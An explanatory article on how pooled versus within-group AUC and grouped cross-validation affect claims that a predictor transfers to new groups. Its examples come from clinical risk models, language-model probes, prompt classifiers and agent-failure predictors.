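# Pooled cross-validation scores and whether a predictor transfers to new groups

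## What it means for a predictor to transfer, and how cross-validation sums it up

A predictor is any rule or model that gives each case a score for how likely some outcome is. Examples are a hospital's formula for the risk of death and a program that estimates whether a language model's answer is right. People build predictors on the data they have and then use them on data from somewhere else, such as another hospital or a new set of questions. A group is a set of cases that share a source, and a predictor transfers when it still works on a group absent from its training data. Medical statisticians speak of reproducibility when the new population resembles the old one and of transportability when it is deliberately different (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*).

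To test whether a predictor transfers before a new group is available, researchers have to simulate a new group with the groups they already have. Cross-validation does this and produces several batches of predictions, which published work commonly combines into one score. Two standard ways of combining them can lead to opposite conclusions about the same predictions.

### Cross-validation, folds and groups

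Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a language model's internal activations to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. They recorded the activations at the end of each question, before the model produced any answer, and averaged them separately over the questions it went on to get right and the questions it got wrong. The predictor is the direction from one average to the other, and a new question's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. A simple classifier of this kind, fitted to a model's internal states, is called a probe. They fitted the probe to trivia questions and also tested it on questions about cities, notable people, Olympic medals and arithmetic. Each of these datasets is a group.

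Testing a predictor on its own training cases overstates its performance, since the fitting has already adapted to them. In k-fold cross-validation, the tester divides the cases into k parts, called folds, with ten being a common choice. The tester fits the predictor on all but one fold, scores the cases in the fold left out, and repeats this for each fold, so that every case has a score from a predictor fitted without it. Developers usually put none of these k slightly different predictors into use, and instead fit another to all the data. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) stress in *Model validation in machine learning* that cross-validation estimates the performance of the whole learning procedure on new data.

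How the tester draws the folds determines in what sense the test questions are new. Suppose the questions come from twenty benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). If the tester shuffles them all together, each fold contains questions from every benchmark, so the predictor is always tested on benchmarks it trained on. In grouped cross-validation, each fold is one or more whole benchmarks, so every test question comes from a benchmark that was not used in training. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports both kinds of test for predictors of 15 language models' success, using ordinary ten-fold cross-validation and then withholding entire tasks or entire benchmarks from training. Only the tests that withhold entire benchmarks are evidence of how a predictor will do on a new benchmark. In medicine, the grouped version is called internal-external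 cross-validation. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) recommends it for seeing how much performance varies between hospitals or datasets.

### AUC, worked by hand

A predictor of a yes-or-no outcome is usually scored by its AUC, also written AUROC and known in medicine as the c statistic. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Equivalently, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

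Here are six questions, with "right" as the positive outcome:

| Question | Model's answer | Score | Score after dividing the odds by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| B | right | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| C | wrong | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| D | right | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| E | wrong | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| F | wrong | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Three right answers and three wrong ones make nine pairs. A and B each score above C, E and F, which gives 3 points each. D scores below C, ties with E and scores above F, which gives 1.5 points. The total is 7.5 out of 9, an AUC of 0.83.

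A predictor that gives every question the same score ties all nine pairs and gets exactly 0.5. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* makes this point about a model's average accuracy, the most common baseline in AI evaluation. Average accuracy can help in choosing between models, but it can't predict which questions a given model will miss.

The last column of the table divides the odds of each score by three. The odds of a probability p are p/(1−p), so 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 0.75. On the log-odds scale (the natural logarithm of the odds), this is the same as subtracting a constant, about 1.1, from every score. The six questions stay in the same order, so all nine comparisons come out as before and the AUC is still 0.83. Any other strictly increasing change of scale also leaves the AUC unchanged. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues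 rely on this property, which lets them report an AUC for their probe without converting its score, a position along a line, into a probability.

The average score has changed, though, from 0.53, which was close to the actual fraction of right answers (one half), to 0.33. If we trust any answer that scores above 0.5, we accept A, B and C under the original scores but only A under the new ones.

The same thing happens with real scores. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence that language models stated in their own answers with whether the answers were correct. Across 1,953 answers, the AUC was 0.610. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to turn scores into better probabilities, left the AUC at 0.610 but reduced the expected calibration error from 0.299 to 0.034. This error is roughly the average gap between the predicted probability and the share of answers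 that were right, so the AUC did not reflect a large improvement in the probabilities.

### Calibration: the level and the spread

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose a predictor gives 100 questions in a new benchmark a score of 0.8 and another 100 a score of 0.2. If the model gets 80 of the first hundred right and 20 of the second, the predictor is calibrated on that benchmark.

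Now suppose the correct values are 57 and 8. Both predictions are too high by the same amount on the log-odds scale (the 1.1 from the table). This is an intercept error, which means the scores are too high or too low by a constant throughout a group. Such errors are common in new places. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Calibration* that rates of disease vary widely between hospitals and regions, and that the variables in a risk model often explain only part of the difference. A formula developed where the disease is common will then overstate the risk where it is rare.

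Or suppose the model gets 67 and 33 right. The predictions then point in the right direction but are too extreme at both ends. The calibration slope measures this by how steeply the true log-odds rise with the predicted log-odds. The ideal slope is 1, and here it is 0.5. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. The average prediction here is exactly correct, at 100 right answers out of 200, so comparing only the averages would not reveal the problem. Riley and colleagues show a milder real example, a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack that predicted the total number of deaths to within about one percent but had a slope of 0.72.

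### Three questions inside "does it transfer?"

When somebody has to choose among cases that all come from one new group, what matters is whether the predictor ranks them correctly within that group. For example, a company with time to check 50 of today's answers from a new product wants the doubtful ones at the top of the list. A constant error in the scores doesn't matter, because it leaves the order unchanged. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) make the same argument for medicine. They argue that the useful test of a risk model is how well it separates patients in the same hospital, because doctors decide whom to treat within their own hospital.

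**Are the probabilities right in the new group?** Someone forecasting how many of the next thousand answers will be wrong needs accurate probabilities, and so does a patient whose doctor quotes one. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of couples considering IVF. A model that strongly overstates the chance of a live birth gives them false hope, even if it ranks treatments well.

A predictor can rank answers from new models well and still be poorly calibrated on them. Hayes and colleagues trained a separate model to judge the correctness of answers from seven language models, then applied it to answers from others. On four open models not used in its training, the AUC was between 0.79 and 0.83, so it kept much of its ability to rank answers, but the calibration error was between 0.21 and 0.30. About a hundred labelled answers from each new model were enough to reduce the error to between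 0.05 and 0.08. Someone still has to know that this correction is needed and have the labels to make it.

**Does the old threshold give the expected error rates?** Many predictors are used in a fixed rule, such as "release the answer if the score is above 0.5" or "offer treatment if the risk is above 20%". Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of cardiovascular risk with nearly equal AUCs, QRISK2-2011 (0.771) and NICE Framingham (0.776). At the 20% threshold, the well-calibrated QRISK2-2011 selects 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74. NICE Framingham, despite its slightly higher AUC, overestimates risk and selects 206.

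Even when a predictor's probabilities are well calibrated, some kinds of error rate at a fixed threshold can change from one group to another. In the earlier example of a calibrated predictor with 100 questions at 0.8 and 100 at 0.2, 100 answers are wrong, and a threshold of 0.5 lets through 20 of them, or 20%. On an easier benchmark, with 180 questions at 0.8 and 20 at 0.2, the same predictor could still be perfectly calibrated, but 52 answers would be wrong and the threshold would let through 36 of them, or 69%. Conversely, a miscalibrated predictor can still work well at the threshold people use. Riley and colleagues' heart-attack model overstates high risks, but it is accurate between 5% and 10%, where they expect doctors to set the threshold, so the error may matter little in practice.

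All of this concerns one group at a time, but some uses require comparing cases from different groups. A reviewer working through a single queue of answers from every product wants the worst answers first, whichever product they come from. If one product gets harder questions than the others, the score should reflect that. The test should match the use. *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* (2026), an audit of systems that judge whether people perform exercises correctly, computes the AUC both within each person and across people, and concludes that neither is the correct measure for every deployment.

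### Two ways to get one number

Grouped cross-validation produces held-out predictions for every group, which the tester can summarize in two ways. The pooled score is a single metric computed on all the held-out predictions together. The per-group scores come from computing the metric within each held-out group, and the tester can list or average them. Medical papers often use the terms "overall" and "within-cluster" performance instead, as *Prediction models for clustered data* does.

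Both methods are widely used. In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, Forman and Scholz looked informally through dozens of articles and found that most did not specify how they had combined the folds. Version 3.6.1 of WEKA, a popular machine-learning toolkit, even merged the predictions in one of its interfaces and averaged over folds in another.

For accuracy, the pooled score and the average across folds differ only in how they weight the folds. Baygin and colleagues give an example with one fold of 10 cases at 90% accuracy and one of 90 cases at 80%. The average is 85%, which is the expected accuracy on a fold picked at random. The pooled accuracy is 81%, which is the chance that a case picked at random was predicted correctly.

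Pooling affects AUC in another way, because AUC compares pairs of cases. Merging the groups creates pairs whose two cases come from different groups. With twenty benchmarks of equal size and equal accuracy, 19 out of 20 pairs are of this kind. The pooled AUC therefore depends on whether a score of 0.6 on one benchmark means the same as 0.6 on another. In cross-validation, the two scores usually also come from different fitted predictors. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007) state in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* that pooling assumes the outputs of all folds are comparable, so that they can be ranked together.

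Averaging makes no such assumption, but it has other problems. A group in which every answer is right has no AUC, because it has no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare. In small groups the AUC is very noisy. The choice of weights can also change the average considerably. Across 35 European hospitals, van Klaveren and colleagues got averages from 0.75 to 0.84 for the same risk model, depending on how they weighted the hospitals.

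The pooled score and the average can disagree in either direction. A predictor whose scores reflect only how hard each benchmark is will rank many answers from easy benchmarks above many from hard ones, so it can get a good pooled AUC even though it does no better than chance within each benchmark. A predictor that ranks questions well within each benchmark can still get a low pooled AUC if its scores are too high on one benchmark and too low on another, because the combined ranking is then poor. Pooling therefore requires scores to be comparable across benchmarks, which Forman and Scholz describe as an extra requirement that researchers usually do not intend, since most people who report an AUC care about ranking and not calibration.

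## Choosing what to hold out: random cases or whole groups

Before pooling or averaging held-out predictions, an analyst has to choose whether each fold holds out random cases or whole groups. Shuffled folds test a predictor on new cases from groups in its training data, while grouped folds test it on new groups. The shuffled score is usually higher, sometimes by a wide margin, and is easy to mistake for evidence about new groups.

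### Scoring well by recognizing the group

Baygin and colleagues construct an example with brain recordings from 30 people, 15 with a condition and 15 without. Each person contributes 20 short stretches of signal. The predictor gets 97% of the stretches right when the tester shuffles all 600 into ten folds, but 71% when each fold is one whole person.

The numbers are invented for teaching, but the mechanism is real. All 20 stretches from a person have the same label, and the person's anatomy and the recording equipment leave traces in each one. If some of a person's stretches are in the training data, the predictor can label the others by matching them to that person, without learning anything about the condition. This matching doesn't work for new people. Reshuffling and averaging over many runs doesn't fix the problem, because it only gives a steadier estimate of performance on people whose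 data the predictor was trained on.

Text has similar shortcuts. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tests probes that estimate a language learner's level from a language model's internal states. The essays often come from exams that set a topic for each level, so a probe can infer the level from the topic instead of the learner's skill. Withholding a whole collection of essays lowers the probe's test score if that collection pairs topics and levels differently, though the probe can still learn the shortcut from the training essays.

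### Grouped cross-validation, step by step

1. Decide what counts as a group.
2. Set one whole group aside, or several if there are many.
3. Using only the remaining groups, carry out every step that learns from data. This includes filling in missing values, rescaling, selecting features, fitting the predictor, calibrating its probabilities and choosing a threshold.
4. If some settings need tuning, run a second, inner cross-validation within the training groups and keep groups whole there too. Then refit on all the training groups with the best settings.
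5. Score the held-out group once, without changing anything.
6. Repeat from step 2 until every group has had its turn.
7. Fit the predictor for actual use on all the groups, with the same procedure.

People most often break step 3 by preparing the data before they split it. Baygin and colleagues show the effect with 60 cases whose labels are random, so that no predictor can truly beat 50%. Selecting the most promising features on all 60 cases before cross-validating gives an accuracy of 93.3%, compared with 51.7% for selecting them afresh inside each training set. Rescaling before the split can also leak information, even though it doesn't use the labels, because the averages used in training then include data from the held-out group.

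The inner folds in step 4 also need to hold out whole groups, because inner cross-validation that splits individual cases at random favors settings that help the predictor recognize groups. The outer score is still a fair test on new groups, but the tester has tuned the predictor for the wrong task. With ten outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidate settings, the tester has to fit 1,010 models to tune and test the predictor. A tester who fixes every setting in advance can skip the inner round and fit only ten.

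### The same design under other names

Several fields use this design. In medicine, de Jong, Moons and colleagues (2021), in *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies*, describe internal-external cross-validation as a way to test a model's transportability several times during development. An earlier paper, *Developing and validating risk prediction models in an individual participant data meta-analysis*, applies it to pooled medical studies, leaving out one study at a time, and adds that poor performance in some omitted studies may identify populations to which the model doesn't generalize.

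Medical researchers have been slow to adopt it. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* (Wynants, Kent and colleagues, 2019) examined 50 randomly chosen studies that had built cardiovascular risk models on data from several centers. Only one used this kind of cross-validation, and 39 ignored the grouping of patients in their analysis. A common alternative is to split all the patients at random into two parts and call the second part an external test. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) rejects that label because in a large dataset the two parts differ only by chance.

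Ecologists use blocked cross-validation, in which each fold is a block of neighboring places or a stretch of time, because nearby observations tend to resemble each other. Baygin and colleagues cite work by Roberts and colleagues on cross-validation for data with temporal, spatial or hierarchical structure. In machine learning, holding out a whole group is usually called leave-one-domain-out. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied this established method to classifiers of malicious prompts, where researchers had not been using it.

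### Fomin's test of prompt classifiers

A prompt classifier is meant to catch malicious input before a language model acts on it. Papers have reported AUCs above 0.99 for such classifiers, typically on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. Fomin assembled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and fitted probes to the activations of four language models. The main probe is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. Fomin tested it first with five shuffled folds and then by holding out one whole dataset at a time. Two of the datasets were so alike that Fomin merged them, which left 17 to hold out.

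| Language model | AUC with five shuffled folds | Pooled AUC with whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 points (hundredths of AUC), although the two figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points. For the models other than Llama, Fomin chose which layer's activations to use by accuracy on the held-out datasets, not within the training groups as in step 4. The last three figures in the right-hand column may therefore somewhat overstate performance.

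An official test set doesn't show whether a predictor transfers to new datasets if it comes from a dataset used in training. Six of the datasets have official test sets, and on these the Llama probe's AUC was 0.997. On one of them its accuracy was 94.5%, but this fell to 69.1% when Fomin withheld that whole dataset from training. On another, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. These comparisons are approximate because the paired figures use different samples from each dataset.

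The datasets are easy to tell apart. A second classifier, trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from, was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the main probe. Its accuracy was 96.6% using the output of a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Guessing among 18 datasets would be right about 5.6% of the time. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so for those eleven, the dataset determines the label.

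The gap is well supported, but Fomin's further experiments don't establish that dataset recognition causes all of it. Of the 50 autoencoder features with the largest weights, 14 lost more than half their weight, or changed sign, when a particular dataset was missing from training. Deleting those 14 features lowered the average AUC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin also removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguish the datasets. This reduced accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to help detect malicious prompts too. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

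The results also vary greatly between datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe's accuracy ranged from 42.8% on one malicious dataset to 99.6% on one harmless dataset. Accuracy on a given dataset also depends on the language model. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of the prompts in another malicious dataset, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

Even the stricter figure of 0.912 depends almost entirely on comparisons between datasets, and a predictor can get many of those right by giving whole datasets high or low scores. The dataset sizes and shares of malicious prompts that Fomin lists imply that only about 2% of all malicious-harmless pairs come from within one dataset. The eleven datasets with only one class have no AUC of their own, and about a third of the pairs match a prompt from an all-malicious dataset with one from an all-harmless dataset.

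Within the six mixed datasets, the AUC ranges from 0.655 to 0.994. These figures are better evidence of whether the probe can tell malicious from harmless prompts within one new source. Fomin also compared shuffled and grouped cross-validation on five of these datasets, excluding one that was 95% malicious. Accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the whole dataset was held out.

### Training on the same group, on others and on all

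A low score on a held-out group could mean that the group follows different patterns from the training groups, or that it is hard to predict even for a predictor trained on it. Ordinary grouped cross-validation can't distinguish between these explanations because it never trains on the group it is testing.

Hocking, Thibault and colleagues (2026), in *Same/Other/All K-Fold Cross-Validation*, divide each group into folds and train three predictors for each test fold. They train "Same" on the rest of that group, "Other" on only the other groups, and "All" on both, and they score the three predictors on the same test cases. If Other does about as well as Same, the pattern learned from the other groups transfers to that group. If Other does much worse, the pattern doesn't transfer well, at least with that learning method. Comparing All with Same shows whether adding data from other groups helps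 or hurts when data from the group itself are already available.

One of their examples uses two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and EMNIST, which differ in how their makers processed the images. A neural network trained on MNIST misread 1.2% of the MNIST test digits, and one trained on EMNIST misread 7.0% of them. The 1.2% error rate shows that the test digits are not hard to read, so the difference comes from the change of collection. EMNIST was still useful as additional training data, since a network trained on both collections made fewer errors on MNIST than one trained on MNIST alone.

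Hocking and colleagues classed ten of 20 datasets as having similar subsets and ten as having different ones. The datasets with different subsets included sonar images of four rivers, which they used to find places where sturgeon could spawn. For every river, a linear model trained on that river alone predicted better than one trained on the other rivers or on all four. Most of the datasets that came already split into training and test data had similar subsets, as random splitting would produce. One exception was a set of vowel recordings whose makers had put different speakers in the training and test data.

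Other and Same usually train on different amounts of data, which can change the result. On STL10, a collection of photographs, Other did better or worse than Same depending on which subset was larger. Hocking and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with training sets of equal size. They also test each difference with a paired t-test across the folds, which gives p-values below 10⁻¹⁵ for the digit collections with a linear model. These values overstate the evidence because the folds share much of their training data and so aren't independent. A small p-value for two collections also isn't evidence about a third.

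### Which level to hold out

Groups are often nested within larger groups. A scan belongs to an eye, the eye to a patient, and the patient to a hospital. Baygin and colleagues advise splitting the data at the level the claim is about and keeping everything below that level together. A study has to keep both of a patient's eyes on the same side of the split to support a claim about new patients, and it has to hold out whole hospitals to support a claim about new hospitals. Researchers who combine multi-hospital medical studies usually treat each study as one group, but Debray and colleagues point out that performance can still vary between the hospitals within a study.

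Holding out whole datasets instead of individual people can change the task considerably. *Beyond the Fold* (2026) looks at programs that detect facial movements in images. Their developers often keep each person's images in one fold but take all the people from one dataset. The paper also holds out each of five datasets in turn. The upper lip is raised in 65% of the cases in one dataset and 1% in another, a difference that folds drawn from a single dataset would never include.

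Holding out a group is also a weaker test when a similar group stays in the training data. Fomin's collection had two datasets that contained only harmful requests and had similar activations. The probe's accuracy on the pair was 71.1% when Fomin held out one at a time, but 44.6% when Fomin held out both. Across the whole collection, holding out categories of prompts instead of single datasets lowered the pooled AUC by a further 2.8 points. Related datasets can also share cases. Fomin found 10.5% exact duplicates across the harmless datasets, so some prompts in a held-out dataset were also in the training data.

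Language models can also be related, so a test on a "new" model is easier if the training data include answers from a smaller model of the same family. The two Qwen models in Fomin's study had similar gaps, both about twice as large as those for Llama and Gemma. It would be safer to count them as more than one confirmation but less than two, because they may not be independent.

Holding out whole groups can miss a shortcut that all the groups share, whichever group is held out. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) tests a probe for whether a moral question is framed in terms of rules or consequences, holding out one of four sources at a time. Accuracy was at least 90% on three of the sources, but only 59.4% on a separate set of questions rewritten to remove the familiar wording. Two simple classifiers based on word counts were perfect on the original questions and fell to 50% and 43.8% on the rewritten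 ones. The likely explanation is that the sources shared much of their wording, so holding one out did not test the probe on new wording.

The same problem arises in medicine when a model is used in a different type of hospital. In a simulation using real patient data, Wynants and colleagues developed a model in ten specialist centers to diagnose ovarian cancer. It worked in another specialist center, but in general hospitals, where the cancer was much less common, it predicted 3,126 cases when there were 1,629. Holding out each of the ten centers in turn would not have revealed this overprediction, because all of them were specialist centers.

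### How many groups there are

The number of groups limits what grouped cross-validation can show, however many cases each group contains. Baygin and colleagues note that ten thousand images from three hospitals provide only three tests of transfer to a new hospital. *Developing clinical prediction models* describes models for patients with HIV that researchers tested by leaving out one of three countries at a time, which Baygin and colleagues would count as three experiments. The studies that Wynants and colleagues reviewed had a median of 10 centers, and a quarter had three or fewer.

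Confidence intervals based on cases can hide this. Fomin gives an interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the pooled AUC of 0.912, which is so narrow because the calculation treats the 105,000 prompts as independent. The interval describes the uncertainty from drawing more prompts from the same 17 datasets, and it is of very little use for predicting how well the predictor would do on an eighteenth.

De Jong and colleagues used 11 studies with 10,014 patients to test a simple model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg. In the held-out studies, the AUC ranged from 0.62 to 0.78, with an average of 0.68. The 95% confidence interval for the average was 0.65 to 0.71, but the interval in which they expected the AUC of a new study to fall was wider, at 0.60 to 0.75. Someone planning to use the model in a new place needs the wider interval. That interval depends on an estimate of how much the groups differ,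 and de Jong and colleagues warn that no available method can estimate this reliably with fewer than ten groups.

### When the predictor will stay in known groups

Holding out whole groups can be too pessimistic. A company that builds a predictor for its five hospitals has little use for an estimate of how it would do in a sixth, because the predictor will have trained on past patients from every hospital where it is used. Baygin and colleagues accept that folds with patients from all the sites are right in this situation. They also accept splitting a patient's data when the predictor is meant to use that patient's earlier data, such as to predict the state of the second eye after doctors have examined the first. The All predictor of Hocking and colleagues fits these cases well, and its lead over the Other predictor shows how much pessimism the tester would add by withholding the group.

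The argument has limits even for known groups. The five hospitals will use the predictor on future patients, so the tester still has to keep each patient's records in the same fold and should preferably test on later patients than those in the training data. The argument also applies only when the groups are known. A deployed prompt classifier has to handle whatever its users and attackers write, and little of that will resemble a random draw from 18 public datasets. Shuffled folds are hard to justify for such a classifier, although Fomin notes that holding out whole datasets can also give an estimate that is too high or too low if the datasets don't resemble real traffic.

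For predictors that will be used on both old and new groups, Baygin and colleagues suggest running both kinds of cross-validation and reporting the results separately. They advise against averaging the two, since the average would describe neither situation.

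## How a pooled AUC can be high when ranking inside groups is at chance

However the tester draws the folds, the AUC of the merged held-out predictions compares positive cases with negative cases, both within the same group and between different groups. The larger the share of between-group pairs, the more a predictor can raise this AUC just by telling groups with many positives from groups with few.

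### Splitting the AUC by kind of pair

Suppose the merged data contain P positive cases and N negative ones, which make P × N pairs. The AUC is the share of these pairs that the predictor ranks correctly, with ties counting half, so counting the two kinds of pairs separately gives

pooled AUC = λ × within-group AUC + (1 − λ) × between-group AUC

Here λ is the share of all positive-negative pairs whose two cases come from the same group. If the first group has P₁ positives and N₁ negatives, the second has P₂ and N₂, and so on, then

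λ = (P₁N₁ + P₂N₂ + …) / (P × N)

The within-group AUC in this formula is an average over the groups, weighted by the number of pairs in each. A group whose members all have the same outcome has no pairs, so it doesn't count toward the average.

If K groups have the same size and the same base rate (share of positives), each has P/K positives and N/K negatives. Together they contain K × (P/K) × (N/K) = PN/K within-group positive-negative pairs out of PN in total, so λ = 1/K. If the groups are 500 problems, λ is 0.2%.

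In real data, λ can be much smaller than 1/K. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) studied predictors of whether an AI agent will fail at a task, using collections of repeated attempts at the same tasks. One collection has 67,074 runs on 6,306 coding tasks. With equal groups, λ would be 0.016%, but it is 0.0034%, largely because only 28% of the tasks had both a success and a failure. Raising the within-task AUC from 0.5 to 1 would add less than 0.00002 to the pooled AUC if the between-task part stayed the same.

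The between-task part would usually change too, since a predictor that detects when a run is going badly will also score that run lower than successful runs on other tasks. A high pooled AUC is therefore compatible with good ranking inside groups, but isn't evidence of it.

Medical statisticians have long separated within-group pairs from between-group pairs, and van Klaveren and colleagues build on that work. For two groups, *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) also splits the between-group part by direction, using a measure from Kallus and Zhou. Comparing positives from the first group with negatives from the second can give a very different AUC from the reverse pairing. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) uses the same split mainly to study the opposite problem, a pooled AUC below the within-group AUC, which the next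 section covers.

### An example with three groups

For example, suppose three groups of 100 cases each have base rates of 2%, 10% and 60%. The predictor gives every case its group's base rate as a score, so it uses no information about individual cases beyond their group.

| Group | Score of every case | Positives | Negatives | Within-group pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 2 | 98 | 196 |
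| B | 0.10 | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| C | 0.60 | 60 | 40 | 2,400 |
| All | | 72 | 228 | 3,496 |

There are 72 × 228 = 16,416 pairs in total, so λ = 3,496/16,416 = 0.213. Every within-group pair is a tie, so the within-group AUC is exactly 0.50.

That leaves 12,920 between-group pairs. The predictor gets a pair right when the positive case comes from the group with the higher base rate. C's 60 positives beat the 188 negatives in A and B, which gives 11,280 points, and B's 10 positives beat A's 98 negatives, which gives 980. The predictor gets the other 660 pairs wrong. The between-group AUC is 12,260/12,920 = 0.949, and

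pooled AUC = 0.213 × 0.50 + 0.787 × 0.949 = 0.853

The between-group AUC is so high because most of the positives are in C and most of the negatives are elsewhere. The predictor ranks every positive from A below every negative from C, but A has only two positives.

Suppose another predictor has the same between-group AUC but ranks cases quite well inside each group, with a within-group AUC of 0.80. Its pooled AUC is 0.917. Someone who saw only the two pooled AUCs, 0.853 and 0.917, would probably conclude that both predictors are good and the second is slightly better.

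The base rates in this example come from Pega's *Your 85 AUC Is Probably a Lie (Here's the Math)*, a forum post about software that picks offers for customers. Its simulation of 100,000 customer interactions, with random noise added to the scores, gives a pooled AUC of 0.846 and a within-offer average of 0.504. The pooled figure is slightly lower than 0.853 because the noise sometimes puts cases from the 2% group above cases from the 10% group. Replacing the noise with the customers' true probabilities raises the within-offer average to 0.749 but the pooled AUC only to 0.889. When all three offers have a base rate of 30%, the pooled and within-offer figures agree.

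### Where a predictor gets information about groups

Most predictors don't receive a group's base rate as an input, so they have to infer it. When folds are shuffled randomly, they can do this by learning to identify each group from its other cases in the training data. Fomin's probes could have done this, with datasets of prompts as the groups.

Grouped folds rule this out, but a predictor can still learn which features hard groups tend to share and use them to score a new group. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a classifier on only a coding task's description and the name of its code repository, and tested it on tasks held out of training. Its pooled AUC was 0.598 on one collection and 0.616 on another. Within tasks its AUC was exactly 0.5, since every run of a task got the same score. They also cite a model by Ge and colleagues that estimates a task's difficulty in advance and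 has an AUC of 0.841 on unseen tasks. Published AUCs for monitors that track an agent as it works are often between 0.85 and 0.94.

Information of this second kind does transfer. If long and vague task descriptions are also associated with more failures on new tasks, a predictor that has learned this pattern will rank those tasks sensibly. It still can't predict which of two attempts at the same task will fail.

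The level of grouping matters too. If the tester holds out single tasks, a classifier whose input includes the repository's name can still rely on recognizing the repository, because other tasks from it stay in the training data.

### An early case: chest X-rays from two hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients there.

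A much simpler predictor, added after outside review of the analysis, did not use the images. It ranked each X-ray by how common pneumonia was in its hospital's training data, and its AUC was 0.861.

The network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so it had learned something about pneumonia. The published test results imply that about a quarter of the pairs were within a single hospital. They also imply that the AUC for pairs between hospitals was about 0.98, both for the network and for ranking by hospital alone. The network's pooled AUC was 0.07 higher than that of ranking by hospital alone, and practically all of this difference therefore came from pairs within a hospital.

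A second network, trained only to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. It partly used the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most regions of an image were each enough to identify the hospital.

Zech and colleagues also tested the network on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana, where its AUC was 0.815. All the Indiana pairs come from a single group, so the fair comparison is with the within-group AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733, and by that standard the network's ranking transferred well. Zech and colleagues instead compare 0.815 with the pooled AUC of 0.931 and treat the drop as a failure to generalize.

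Their next experiment is better evidence of harm. In every training set they drew, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the two hospitals varied. The second column below is calculated from the prevalences.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Ranking by hospital alone | Network, both hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
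| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, the pooled AUC rose and the AUC in Indiana fell. This fits the idea that networks learned less about pneumonia when they could use the hospital to predict the diagnosis. However, the size of the loss is uncertain because the Indiana data contained only 39 positive X-rays and the 95% intervals for the AUCs of 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

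### Early reasoning tokens: 0.849 across problems, 0.496 within them

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) fitted linear probes to a model's hidden states (its internal activations) after the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of this working. After only four tokens, the probes predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUC of 0.84. David concluded that a model's internal assessment of its own success tends to emerge very early. If so, a developer could save compute by stopping attempts that are going to fail almost as soon as they start.

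David's data had one attempt per problem, so λ was zero and the AUC included no comparisons between attempts at the same problem. The AUC therefore couldn't show whether the probe's scores tracked how the attempt was going or how hard the problem was.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separated the two using a public collection of 256 attempts by the model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 math problems. Bulut ran the recorded text back through the model to recover its hidden states, then fitted a probe much like David's, scoring each problem with a probe trained only on other problems. After four tokens, the pooled AUC was 0.849, which reproduces David's result, but the AUC within problems was 0.496, about chance.

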